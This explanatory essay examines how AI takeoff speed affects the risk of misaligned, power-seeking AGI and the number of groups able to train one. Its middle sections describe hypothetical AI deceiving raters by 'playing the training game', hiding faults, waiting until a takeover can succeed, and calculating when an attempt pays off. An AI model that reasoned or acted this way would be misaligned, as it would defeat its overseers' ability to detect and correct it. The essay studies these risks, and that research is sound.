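# Takeoff speed, the risk of misaligned AGI, and the number of groups able to train one

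## What takeoff speed is, and the two claims made for a slower one

AI takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts months or less. People who study the risks of advanced AI tend to consider a slow takeoff safer. The online essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes this as the common view and agrees with it only in part. Two of the claims made for a slower takeoff are that it lowers the chance that developers train a powerful system with power-seeking goals, and that it limits how many groups can train such a system.

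### AGI, misalignment and power-seeking

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Authors differ on how skilled those people must be. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also see no fundamental obstacle that would prevent a takeoff by holding AI at the human level.

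A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system that pursues the intended goals but fails at them is incompetent, not misaligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of an AI that loses money trading stocks because it misjudged a price. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company.

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding and penalising its behaviour, and whatever goals the system has come out of that process rather than being written line by line. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes two ways this can go wrong. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the literal objective without doing what its developers intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned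 to earn the most points by going in circles, crashing and catching fire, without heading for the finish. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards, which makes the problem hard to catch by watching the system train.

Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction in ways the developers did not intend. A lot of misaligned behaviour is not power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. This could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to extend its control. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who wanted to take back control of the grid.

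The usual reason to expect misaligned systems to seek power is instrumental convergence. Money, computing capacity and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so a system that plans ahead and understands what power would do for it has a reason to acquire them, whatever its goal. Carlsmith points to a rudimentary case in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space and rewarded them only for hiding and finding. The teams learned to grab the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and the argument is meant for much more capable systems.

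### Three definitions of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and classified takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, lists his categories. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, measure roughly the same interval, but also allow it to end when AI does almost all economically productive work. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) used a test based on the world economy instead of measuring how long AI takes to become more capable.

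| | What the author measures | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Months or years | Minutes to days |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near-human AI to AI far beyond people in almost all areas | Years or decades | No such category | Months, weeks or days |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | Output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles | No such category | The one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling |

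These writers define a slow takeoff differently. A takeoff of three years is moderate for Bostrom and slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. On Christiano's test it could be slow or fast, depending on how much weaker AI had already changed the economy. Christiano looks at economic output because he expects someone to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI, and expects that version to transform the world already. Both growth rates in his test are far above the roughly 3 percent of an ordinary year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent.

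Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, checked how often history has broken Christiano's pattern. He looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The earlier case is less certain because the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

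World output is an imperfect measure of AI progress, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that while AI remains a small part of the economy, even rapid AI growth barely changes the total. Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of an economy of size 100 and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. Total output rises to 106, 121 and 172 over three years, and then to 367 in the fourth. Output doubles in that fourth year without having doubled over the four years before it, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed.

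### Four things people mean by "slow"

In arguments about takeoff, "slow" can refer to how long the takeoff lasts, how large the steps are, how far away AGI is, or whether one actor ends up far ahead of the others. These often go together, but none guarantees another.

People confuse step size with duration more often than they confuse any other property with it. Progress is continuous when each system improves a little on the last one, and discontinuous when a system jumps far above the earlier trend. Carlsmith calls a takeoff discontinuous if it moves much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. Shah and colleagues, whose safety plan relies on continuity, define it relative to inputs. They assume there will be no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort grow relatively gradually. They explicitly assume nothing about calendar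 time, because AI systems that do research could make these inputs grow very quickly.

So a takeoff can be continuous and short. If a developer trains a slightly better model every month, and its twelfth model is far beyond human ability, the takeoff is continuous and takes a year. The researcher Tom Davidson has forecast a roughly similar but slightly longer takeoff. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts the forecast at about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is too steep to ski down safely.

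Some people want to drop the word "slow" for this reason. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word has come to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time. That could happen if useful weaker systems come first and help build the stronger ones.

Timelines, meaning how long it takes until AGI arrives, are also a separate matter. A person can expect AGI in forty years with superintelligence a few weeks later, or AGI very soon followed by a decade of gradual improvement. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for combining an early start with a gradual takeoff, a position OpenAI took in 2023.

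The remaining property is concentration. Carlsmith calls a takeoff concentrated if one actor or group (possibly the misaligned AI itself) ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else. Christiano combined concentration with step size when he contrasted a breakthrough within a small group, which he called "fast takeoff", with an acceleration that is both continuous and distributed. Carlsmith treats the two as separate, so a takeoff can be fast, continuous and distributed at once.

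He also distinguishes all of these from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that the abilities of the most advanced systems grow explosively, at least for a time. An intelligence explosion might produce a fast takeoff, but it need not, because the feedback can peter out. A takeoff can also be fast without one, for instance if someone suddenly uses a stock of idle computing power or unapplied methods, known as an overhang.

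### Slow technology and deliberate pacing

Bostrom described the speed of takeoff with a simple ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to succeed. Takeoff can therefore be slow for two reasons. If recalcitrance is high, every developer moves slowly. If recalcitrance is low, takeoff is slow only when developers apply less effort than they could. Holding progress below the speed they could reach is called pacing.

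*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes the deliberate kind in an economic model of competing AI companies. In the model, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and it takes 18 months at full speed. Progress is smooth but accelerates, so the first half takes about 15 months and the second about three. A company can slow down by giving a smaller share of its computing power to capability research, or by pausing that research.

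In Gan's model, installed computing power keeps doubling every six months even if the company slows down. The company therefore reaches each later level of ability with more hardware than it would have had at full speed, and it could use that hardware to speed up again. The main practical difference between the two kinds of slow takeoff is that technical difficulty slows careless developers as much as careful ones, while a paced takeoff stays slow only as long as every developer near the front keeps to the pace, by choice or because it is forced to.

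### The two claims

The claim about goals is that if two takeoffs have the same starting and ending levels of AI, developers in the longer one are less likely to train a powerful system with power-seeking goals.

The claim about goals concerns what comes out of training, not whether a misaligned system could take power. A system may try and fail, which Carlsmith calls correction. His easy case is a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A slow takeoff might help with correction in many ways. Companies would have longer to secure their computers, for example, and any one system would be less likely to outclass all the others. But a slow takeoff could bring these benefits even if every powerful system came out of training with power-seeking goals, so evidence for them is not evidence for the claim about goals.

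One of the two claims is that a slower takeoff leaves fewer actors able to train AGI. An actor is a company, state or other group, and it is able to train AGI if it has the computing power, staff and methods to do so. Renting access to another actor's system does not count. The number of actors is separate from concentration, since ten companies might be able to train AGI while one of them stays far ahead.

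How a delay affects the number of groups able to train AGI depends on when one counts them. If everyone's progress slips by two years, fewer groups will be able to train AGI on any given date. But by the end of the takeoff, the laggards will have had two more years to catch up. Carlsmith expects the number of groups able to build such systems to grow over time once anyone can, unless someone actively tries to prevent it.

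He also thinks that more actors mean more risk, because some of them will probably be overconfident or reckless even if most are careful. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are less sure that having fewer actors is better. They see some advantages in a multipolar outcome, where several actors have comparable AI and none dominates. It would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power, and would be less exposed to the failure of any single system.

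The two claims may have opposite implications for the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to give safety researchers a better idea of the systems they are dealing with, and to give competitors time to catch up. If both claims are right, a slower takeoff makes each system safer but increases the number of systems. Whether the total risk falls then depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that two groups each have a 10 percent chance of training a power-seeking AGI, and that a slower takeoff halves this chance but raises the number of groups to ten. If the groups' results are independent, the chance that at least one of them trains such a system rises from 19 to 40 percent. But the results are surely not independent. As Carlsmith notes, the difficulty of alignment is common to all the groups, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the number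 of groups would make no difference, and the chance would fall from 10 to 5 percent.

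## Arguments about whether gradual progress prevents power-seeking goals

A slower takeoff gives developers more time with AI systems that are weaker than the dangerous ones. People who think this would keep power-seeking goals out of AI expect developers to find faults while the faults are still harmless, take smaller steps from one system to the next, use each system to help align its successor, and do far more safety research once the danger is close. Carlsmith adds an argument about what a system could gain by seizing power, but it concerns the system's behaviour more than its goals. Some of these arguments require a long takeoff and others require continuous progress, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

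### Finding faults in weaker systems

The researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that in a slow takeoff, faults will show up in weaker systems, where developers can study and fix them. Christiano likewise expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and from trial and error. In a comment on Christiano's argument, Sam Marks, another researcher, suggested that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the deception and try again.

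Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy for early AGI on this idea. A child bowling for the first time will almost certainly roll the ball into the gutter unless the lane has bumpers. The essay recommends making similar safeguards for AI a top priority, so that developers can notice and correct a misaligned model even if they don't know how to reliably train an aligned one.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected in reply to Shlegeris that developers can remove the visible signs of a fault without removing its cause. If they train a model until they no longer see it misbehave, they reward it for hiding the fault as much as for not having it.

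Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes how this could happen. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then gives it varied tasks, such as writing software and advising on business decisions, and rewards it largely according to how people rate the results. Cotra argues that a model capable enough to do research would also understand that it is a model in training and know what its raters like.

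Such a model can sometimes get more reward by deceiving its raters, for example by telling them what they already believe when it knows they are wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training the model, Alex, in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably get more reward if it lied about this, or at least stated it gently. She calls this strategy "playing the training game", meaning that Alex does whatever its raters will reward, even when they intended something else.

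Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, ask Alex to explain its choices, or set up situations that tempt Alex to misbehave and penalise it if it does. Cotra expects these measures to make Alex safe and honest in everyday use, as far as Magma's researchers can tell. But the measures only change which behaviour earns the most reward. Honesty would earn as much reward as playing the training game only if Magma removed every training situation in which Alex could tell that deception would earn more.

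Warning signs don't solve this either. Suppose Magma catches Alex bypassing the company's security and gives it a large penalty. Alex learns to avoid actions that people could discover and punish later. Nobody could punish a takeover that succeeded before they had time to respond, so the penalty teaches Alex to wait until it can carry out that kind of takeover.

This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If researchers train a fault away and never see anything like it again, the model may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned what they test for. They can't find out which by giving it a real chance to take over the world. Cotra thinks people could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence for years, possibly until a few months before a takeover attempt.

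Her argument weakens the case for a slow takeoff less than it might seem to, though. She assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions. She also assumes a rapid takeoff, although that is not what she most expects. She says this makes the scenario scarier because people have less time to experiment on precursors and develop safer training methods. One method she mentions is giving a model feedback on its internal computation as well as its behaviour. Another is a set of techniques meant to help human supervision keep up with models as they improve, although she saw no strong evidence in 2022 that this was feasible. A longer takeoff would help if developers used the time to work on methods like these. If they only repeated the cycle of testing and penalising, they might end up with models that are better at passing tests. Researchers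 can partly check in the laboratory whether a given method makes models safer or only better at passing tests.

### Taking smaller steps

The less a new system differs from one that developers have already tested, the less room there is for its behaviour to change. But smaller steps mean more steps, and their risks add up. Suppose a single leap to superhuman AI would carry a 20 percent chance of a dangerous change in the system's goals, and developers take ten equal steps instead. If the risk of a step is proportional to its size, each step carries a 2 percent risk and the total is about 18 percent, only slightly less than for the single leap. If the risk grows with the square of the step's size, each step carries a 0.2 percent risk and the total is about 2 percent.

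Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if halving the size of a step more than halves its risk, because there are then twice as many steps. There is some reason to expect this, since developers can test between steps and correct a small change before the next step builds on it, provided their tests would reveal the change.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that one step will be far more dangerous than the rest. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to carry over to a very wide range of new problems, but its good behaviour will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. One reason to expect this difference is that a system with a wrong theory of chemistry will fail at chemistry until the theory is corrected, whereas a system with a goal its developers dislike can succeed at everything it tries. Defenders of the argument often point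 to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people eventually became clever enough to invent contraception and use it to have fewer children.

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for training AI, because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers a comparison to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of abilities that people have today. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. Breeding seems like a better comparison, but it assumes that the breeders can tell friendliness from a good imitation of it, and Cotra argues that AI developers may be unable to.

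The sharp left turn is also partly a prediction that abilities will not spread to new fields gradually. If they spread over several years and many models, the first model whose goals fail to keep up with its abilities should be only slightly more general than the one before it, and probably not yet dangerous. But a long takeoff beforehand would do little to prevent a sharp left turn if the whole change happened while one model was in training.

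### The first critical try

Even if good behaviour kept pace with ability, developers could experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. What they learned would then have to hold for the first AI strong enough to do so, and they couldn't check this in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote about this "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He restated the argument at length in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

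Yudkowsky compares the problem to testing whether you can trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The person may not change between the two loans, but they can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. He also describes the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost contact with three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but its tests on Earth could not reproduce those conditions exactly.

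Yudkowsky argues that even if AI does not become dangerous overnight, people may not have time to adapt. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. France left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected the Germans to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through. In 1940 the Germans attacked there and France fell. Their battalions crossed the border one after another, but France did not have time to learn from the first and rebuild the line before the next arrived.

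This is a good argument that continuity is not enough, but it doesn't show that duration is irrelevant. France would have been far better off if the advance had taken two years. The outcome depends on whether developers can correct faults faster than new ones become dangerous. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he wasn't claiming any of the difficulties he discussed would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

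Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often goes from saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try to saying that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim in a 2026 essay. He says NASA learned a lot from earlier space probes, but not enough to get the Mars Observer into orbit. A commenter on the essay concluded that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and that arguments of this kind can't settle that question. I think the commenter is right, and the same limit applies to the optimists' analogies.

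Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by practising in situations that were less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. He worries that this kind of practice may not work with AI, for example because the systems are actively working against attempts to learn their motives. Success on the first critical try therefore depends heavily on Cotra's problem of telling what a weaker system wants. Developers who can solve it have something like the practice that preceded the Moon landing. Otherwise they will find out what a system wants only during the critical try, when a mistake is most dangerous.

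Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the idea to when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four versions of this advantage.

| Which AI systems would have to seek power | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|
| One system, acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
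| Several systems, acting together | Rely less on AI to guard against other AI, and keep the systems from coordinating |
| Several systems within a short period, without coordinating | Hard to prevent, because blocking coordination is not enough |
| Several systems over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

A slower takeoff makes some AI takeovers easier to prevent. If two systems escape from their developers' control six months apart instead of a few days apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes. But the only way to contain one superhuman system may be to use several others, and those might be able to take over together.

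If people can contain a system, they survive any takeover attempt it makes and can learn from the attempt before they train the next system.

Passing one critical try may not be enough, since developers can go on to build something more powerful. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that the risk then has to fall quickly from one try to the next. If the tries are independent and their risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving all of them shrinks towards zero as the tries continue. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below one half.

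### Using each system to align the next

Gradual progress would give developers a series of AI assistants, each somewhat more capable than the last. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith's picture of how people might solve alignment emphasises using AI for safety work, especially automating alignment research. A slow takeoff would lengthen the period in which AI is good enough to speed up this research but not yet able to take over. A takeoff of a few weeks might not leave time to finish a single project.

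One defence of this approach is that if a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it while systems are still weak, and if it appears late, the earlier systems don't have it and can do much of the research. The commenter who made this argument under Yudkowsky's essay granted that what researchers learn from an early case might not carry over to later systems. Researchers could also fail to notice misalignment that appears early, and hand the work to a system that has it. Yudkowsky mocks the approach by imagining that France kidnaps a German infant and raises him to answer questions, hoping for a moment when he is old enough to predict what Germany will do but too young to think of lying.

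An error could pass from one AI system to the next without any system intending it. A system that helps train its successor might write the test questions, grade the answers or propose the training method. If it makes a small mistake in any of these tasks, its successor may be slightly flawed, and then help train the system after that.

The worst errors are those that damage the means of correcting errors. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to change how the lander managed its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could not receive another update, and NASA permanently lost contact with it. The equivalent in AI development would be a flawed system that maintains the tests developers use to find flaws.

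Developers could reduce this danger by having people check samples of the work, using differently trained models to check one another, and keeping older systems that they have more reason to trust. These checks catch honest mistakes better than deliberate ones. They also take time, and a developer that replaces its best model every month has much less time to review the research behind the last one than a developer that replaces it every two years.

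### Doing more safety work when the danger is near

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect safety research to be several times more valuable during a slow takeoff, because researchers will be able to aim it better. They also expect much more of it. They think that once the danger seems imminent, public support could match or exceed the support for work on climate change, which could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much work on a good outcome as people had done before. A slow takeoff also leaves more time for research that has to happen in sequence, with each project building on the last.

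Their figure is a guess about how society would react, and it could be wrong because people may get used to AI. Each year that AI improves without a catastrophe makes the next warning easier to dismiss, and by then companies and governments may depend on AI too much to want to stop. Cotra expects similar pressure on the people who interpret the evidence. A model that plays the training game could still help cure diseases and cut carbon emissions, and any country or company that held back could fall behind its rivals.

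A gradual danger also lacks an obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Scientists also examined whether experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could cause a global catastrophe. In both cases it was clear which event to check. When AI becomes more capable a little at a time, researchers could take each small step without considering the combined effect.

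People don't always become less cautious as they get used to a technology, though. They have lived with nuclear power for decades and still expect it to have extensive safety measures. An AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl might create the same expectation for AI, and a slow takeoff leaves more time for one to happen before any system can take over. But people would have to trace the accident to misalignment, because a failure that looked like ordinary incompetence would lead to a different kind of safety work.

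Cotton-Barratt and Ord want people to push for a slow takeoff, but they want safety researchers today to prepare mainly for a fast one. They reason that a fast takeoff would leave little time for anyone else to do safety work, so research done now would make up a larger share of the total. The benefit they expect from a slow takeoff therefore comes mostly from work that people have not yet done, and the extra time is worth much less if people don't do it.

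### Making takeover less attractive

A misaligned system would not necessarily try to take over. Carlsmith lists what it would have to weigh up: how satisfied it would be without taking over, how much it values the world it would control afterwards, how strongly it objects to the steps along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be for it. If the system values success at $S$, failure at $F$ and its best peaceful option at $B$, and $p$ is the probability of success, a simplified version of the decision is that it tries only if

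$$pS + (1-p)F > B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{B-F}{S-F}.$$

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its best peaceful option is worth 90, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If that option is worth 20, a chance above 20 percent is enough. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk largely skips this calculation because it assumes takeover would be very easy. His example is an AI whose only aim is to make one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Taking over makes little sense if there is even a 1 percent chance that people will respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip.

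A slower takeoff could keep $p$, a system's chance of success, low for longer. But like other aids to correction, this affects the system's behavior and not its goals, so the system will still try to take power if $p$ later rises above the threshold.

A low $p$ could still improve the goals of later systems indirectly. Carlsmith thinks AI agents too weak to take over easily may be extremely useful for improving alignment research and cybersecurity, which could make later systems safer. If these agents have little to gain from rebelling, developers may get useful work out of them even when their goals are not quite right.

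However, a system that holds back because it would probably fail looks the same as one that doesn't want power. A misaligned system that judges its chances well will not make a doomed attempt, so it will not give developers the early warning they hope for. Developers would have to hope that weak systems also judge their chances poorly, which is close to what Marks suggested about deception.

### The case for a fast takeoff

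Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, would be less disruptive than a slow one if developers designed the first systems correctly. Takeoff speed describes how quickly the AI becomes more intelligent, and the world need not change at the same speed, although people tend to picture an intelligence explosion as a physical explosion that throws the world into chaos. A more intelligent system with the right goals would act with more information and skill, so the world would be better off if the system spent less time at the clumsy intermediate stages.

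Sarma's argument does not contradict the claim about goals, because it assumes that developers have already got the goals right and that the goals stay the same as the system improves. Sarma also accepts that a slow takeoff may give people chances to intervene if the first systems have flaws. The argument shows that the benefit of going slowly depends on how likely such flaws are. If developers were nearly certain that their system was aligned, a long takeoff would mostly mean more years with less capable AI. It would also give them more chances to break a working system by mistake while modifying it.

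Few people would claim that kind of certainty about current training methods. Cotra's argument also suggests that developers could not easily gain it by watching how a model behaves.

### When extra time helps

Extra time helps developers avoid power-seeking goals only if they can see the faults while the systems are still weak. Whether they can may depend on why the takeoff is slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss neuromorphic AGI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Its workings would be opaque, which might make it worse at improving itself and so could slow the takeoff, but would also make it harder for people to understand and control. A takeoff that is slow for this reason might be no safer than a faster one with AI that developers can inspect.

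The fixes also have to work on stronger systems. A method that shows what a model is trying to do might carry over, but penalising a model for one kind of lie may not. A long takeoff also gives developers more time to change how they build AI, which could make the fixes less useful. The techniques that made early AI behave well were of little use once machine learning replaced hand-written rules, and a similar change in the middle of a takeoff could make years of safety work obsolete.

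Finally, a slower takeoff gives developers longer to find simple alignment methods that work, but someone has to spend that time on safety. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of neural networks, most of which for decades computed each artificial neuron's output with a sigmoid function, which transmits signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually popularised a much simpler function, which returns the larger of its input and zero and works far better. Yudkowsky expects developers to still have only the alignment equivalent of sigmoids at the first critical try.

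One commenter on his 2026 essay suggests that developers use the time to pause at about the level of AGI and learn what they can from failures. At that level, a mistake might create something like a new criminal organisation but would probably not wipe people out. Every leading developer, including those in China, would have to stop and to judge correctly how much damage such a system could do.

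## Arguments about whether a slower pace leaves fewer groups able to train AGI

A pause like that gets harder to arrange with every developer that has to join it. The number of developers also matters if nobody pauses, because each group that trains AGI might get its goals wrong. Suppose that $n$ groups each train one AGI, that each has a chance $p$ of ending up with a misaligned one, and that their results are independent. The chance that at least one group trains a misaligned AGI is then

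$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If three groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of training a misaligned AGI, the chance that at least one does is 27.1 percent. For six groups at 5 percent each, it is 26.5 percent. A slower takeoff that halved the risk from each group would barely reduce the total risk if it also doubled the number of groups.

In practice, groups copy one another's methods, so they would share some of their failures. Suppose half of each group's risk comes from a flaw in shared methods that would make all the groups fail at once, and the rest comes from independent mistakes. The total risk is then about 19 percent for the three groups and 17 percent for the six, so halving each group's risk slightly more than offsets doubling the number of groups.

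The risk also depends on how careful the extra groups are. Three careful groups, each with a 5 percent risk, have a combined risk of about 14 percent if their results are independent. Adding three more careful groups would raise this to 26.5 percent, while adding one reckless group with a 30 percent risk instead would raise it to 40 percent.

### Why a slower takeoff might leave fewer groups

People who expect a fast takeoff often imagine a small team that finds one decisive insight. In that case, almost any clever team could find it, and nobody would know in advance whom to watch. If progress is as gradual and widely distributed as Christiano expects, each improvement is small and expensive, and companies already earn a lot of money selling weaker AI. A newcomer would have to outspend companies that can reinvest those earnings. A good idea would give it a small advantage, but the incumbents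 could soon copy the idea and combine it with their other advantages.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this picture in writing. Yudkowsky thinks a small change in design can bring a large leap in ability. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which contained little that was new but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also doubts that any earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value.

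These examples are better evidence that abilities can jump than that outsiders will make the jump. Google already owned DeepMind when DeepMind built AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's example of Bitcoin better supports the idea that a small team could make the jump. He knows of no earlier paper that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth as many transactions. But Bitcoin's inventor didn't need a giant data centre to test the idea, and a small team with the missing insight for AGI probably would.

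A group with little hardware might not recognise a useful insight, because it could test the idea, see no gain and drop it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some improvements in training methods pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduces the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 50 in large training runs. Some other improvements that depend on scale bring little benefit in small runs, or make the results worse.

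Cheaper training also benefits the groups that already spend the most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes an access effect, where more groups can afford to train a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, where every group can train a better model for the same money. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders tend to reach each new ability first and can stay ahead while others copy their older work. If an ability appears suddenly once a model passes some threshold, the biggest spenders may have it to themselves for a while.

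The leaders may also respond to lower costs by spending more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* explains that this depends on how easily AI can replace other goods. If it replaces them easily, companies shift more of their spending to AI when training gets cheaper. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos might be very cheap a year later, but that its successor will not be cheaper than Mythos was, because the cost of frontier abilities has been rising for years.

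All of this helps leaders stay ahead, but a group that reaches AGI two years late can still train a misaligned system.

A better reason to expect fewer groups is that a slow takeoff would give governments and companies time to keep some out. Governments could tighten chip controls and negotiate agreements, and companies could protect their methods from theft. Training at the frontier takes large data centres, which governments can find and monitor, and advanced chips, whose supply chain runs through several countries and is fragile enough that a few participants could hold up everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also notes that the transformation would become obvious before the situation was desperate, which would help win governments' support.

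Yudkowsky doubts that an obvious danger would produce this kind of response. His example is Covid, which frightened people but did not lead governments to respond as he thought they should. The American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had mostly secured their own supply. A slow takeoff gives governments the opportunity to limit the number of groups able to train AGI, but they may not take it.

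### Why it might let more groups in

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to be highly multipolar, partly because competitors can catch up and partly because a company that develops AGI commercially will probably license copies to others. Of these two reasons, only catching up adds to the number of groups able to train AGI.

The 2023 reconstruction of OpenAI's case for an early start and a gradual takeoff concedes that a gradual takeoff probably involves more actors, but argues that starting soon would help. At the time there were only a handful of frontier developers, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Later there might be more, as profits grow, barriers to entry fall and employees leave to found rival companies. These later entrants might also be less cautious and less willing to coordinate. But an early start mainly affects how many groups are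 near the front when the takeoff begins. Others could still catch up during the takeoff, and a slow one would give them more time.

Other developers can catch up most easily if only the leader slows down. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap between frontier developers and the rest could narrow if those at the frontier put safety ahead of new abilities. The leader would spend its time on tests and repairs while its rivals copied what it had already done.

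Meanwhile, matching the first AGI gets cheaper. Suppose the first AGI costs 10 billion dollars to train and the cost of training an equally capable system falls threefold every year. If the takeoff lasts 18 months, the cost falls by a factor of $3^{1.5}$, or about 5, before the leader has AI far beyond human ability. Matching the first AGI then costs about 1.9 billion dollars, which only states and very large companies can afford. If the takeoff lasts 69 months, the cost falls by a factor of $3^{5.75}$, or about 550, to about 18 million dollars, which many companies and some universities could afford.

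A leader can hold others back by keeping its methods secret. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo corrects his earlier argument that a leader could keep a large lead this way. In his simple model, a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it has access to. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, a follower that starts three years behind stays three years behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

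Now suppose that the leading project finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public discoveries. The follower can use those discoveries too, so although the leader may still know more, the follower needs much less time to get to where the leader is now. Kokotajlo had overlooked this when he compared leads during the Industrial Revolution with leads during a takeoff. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

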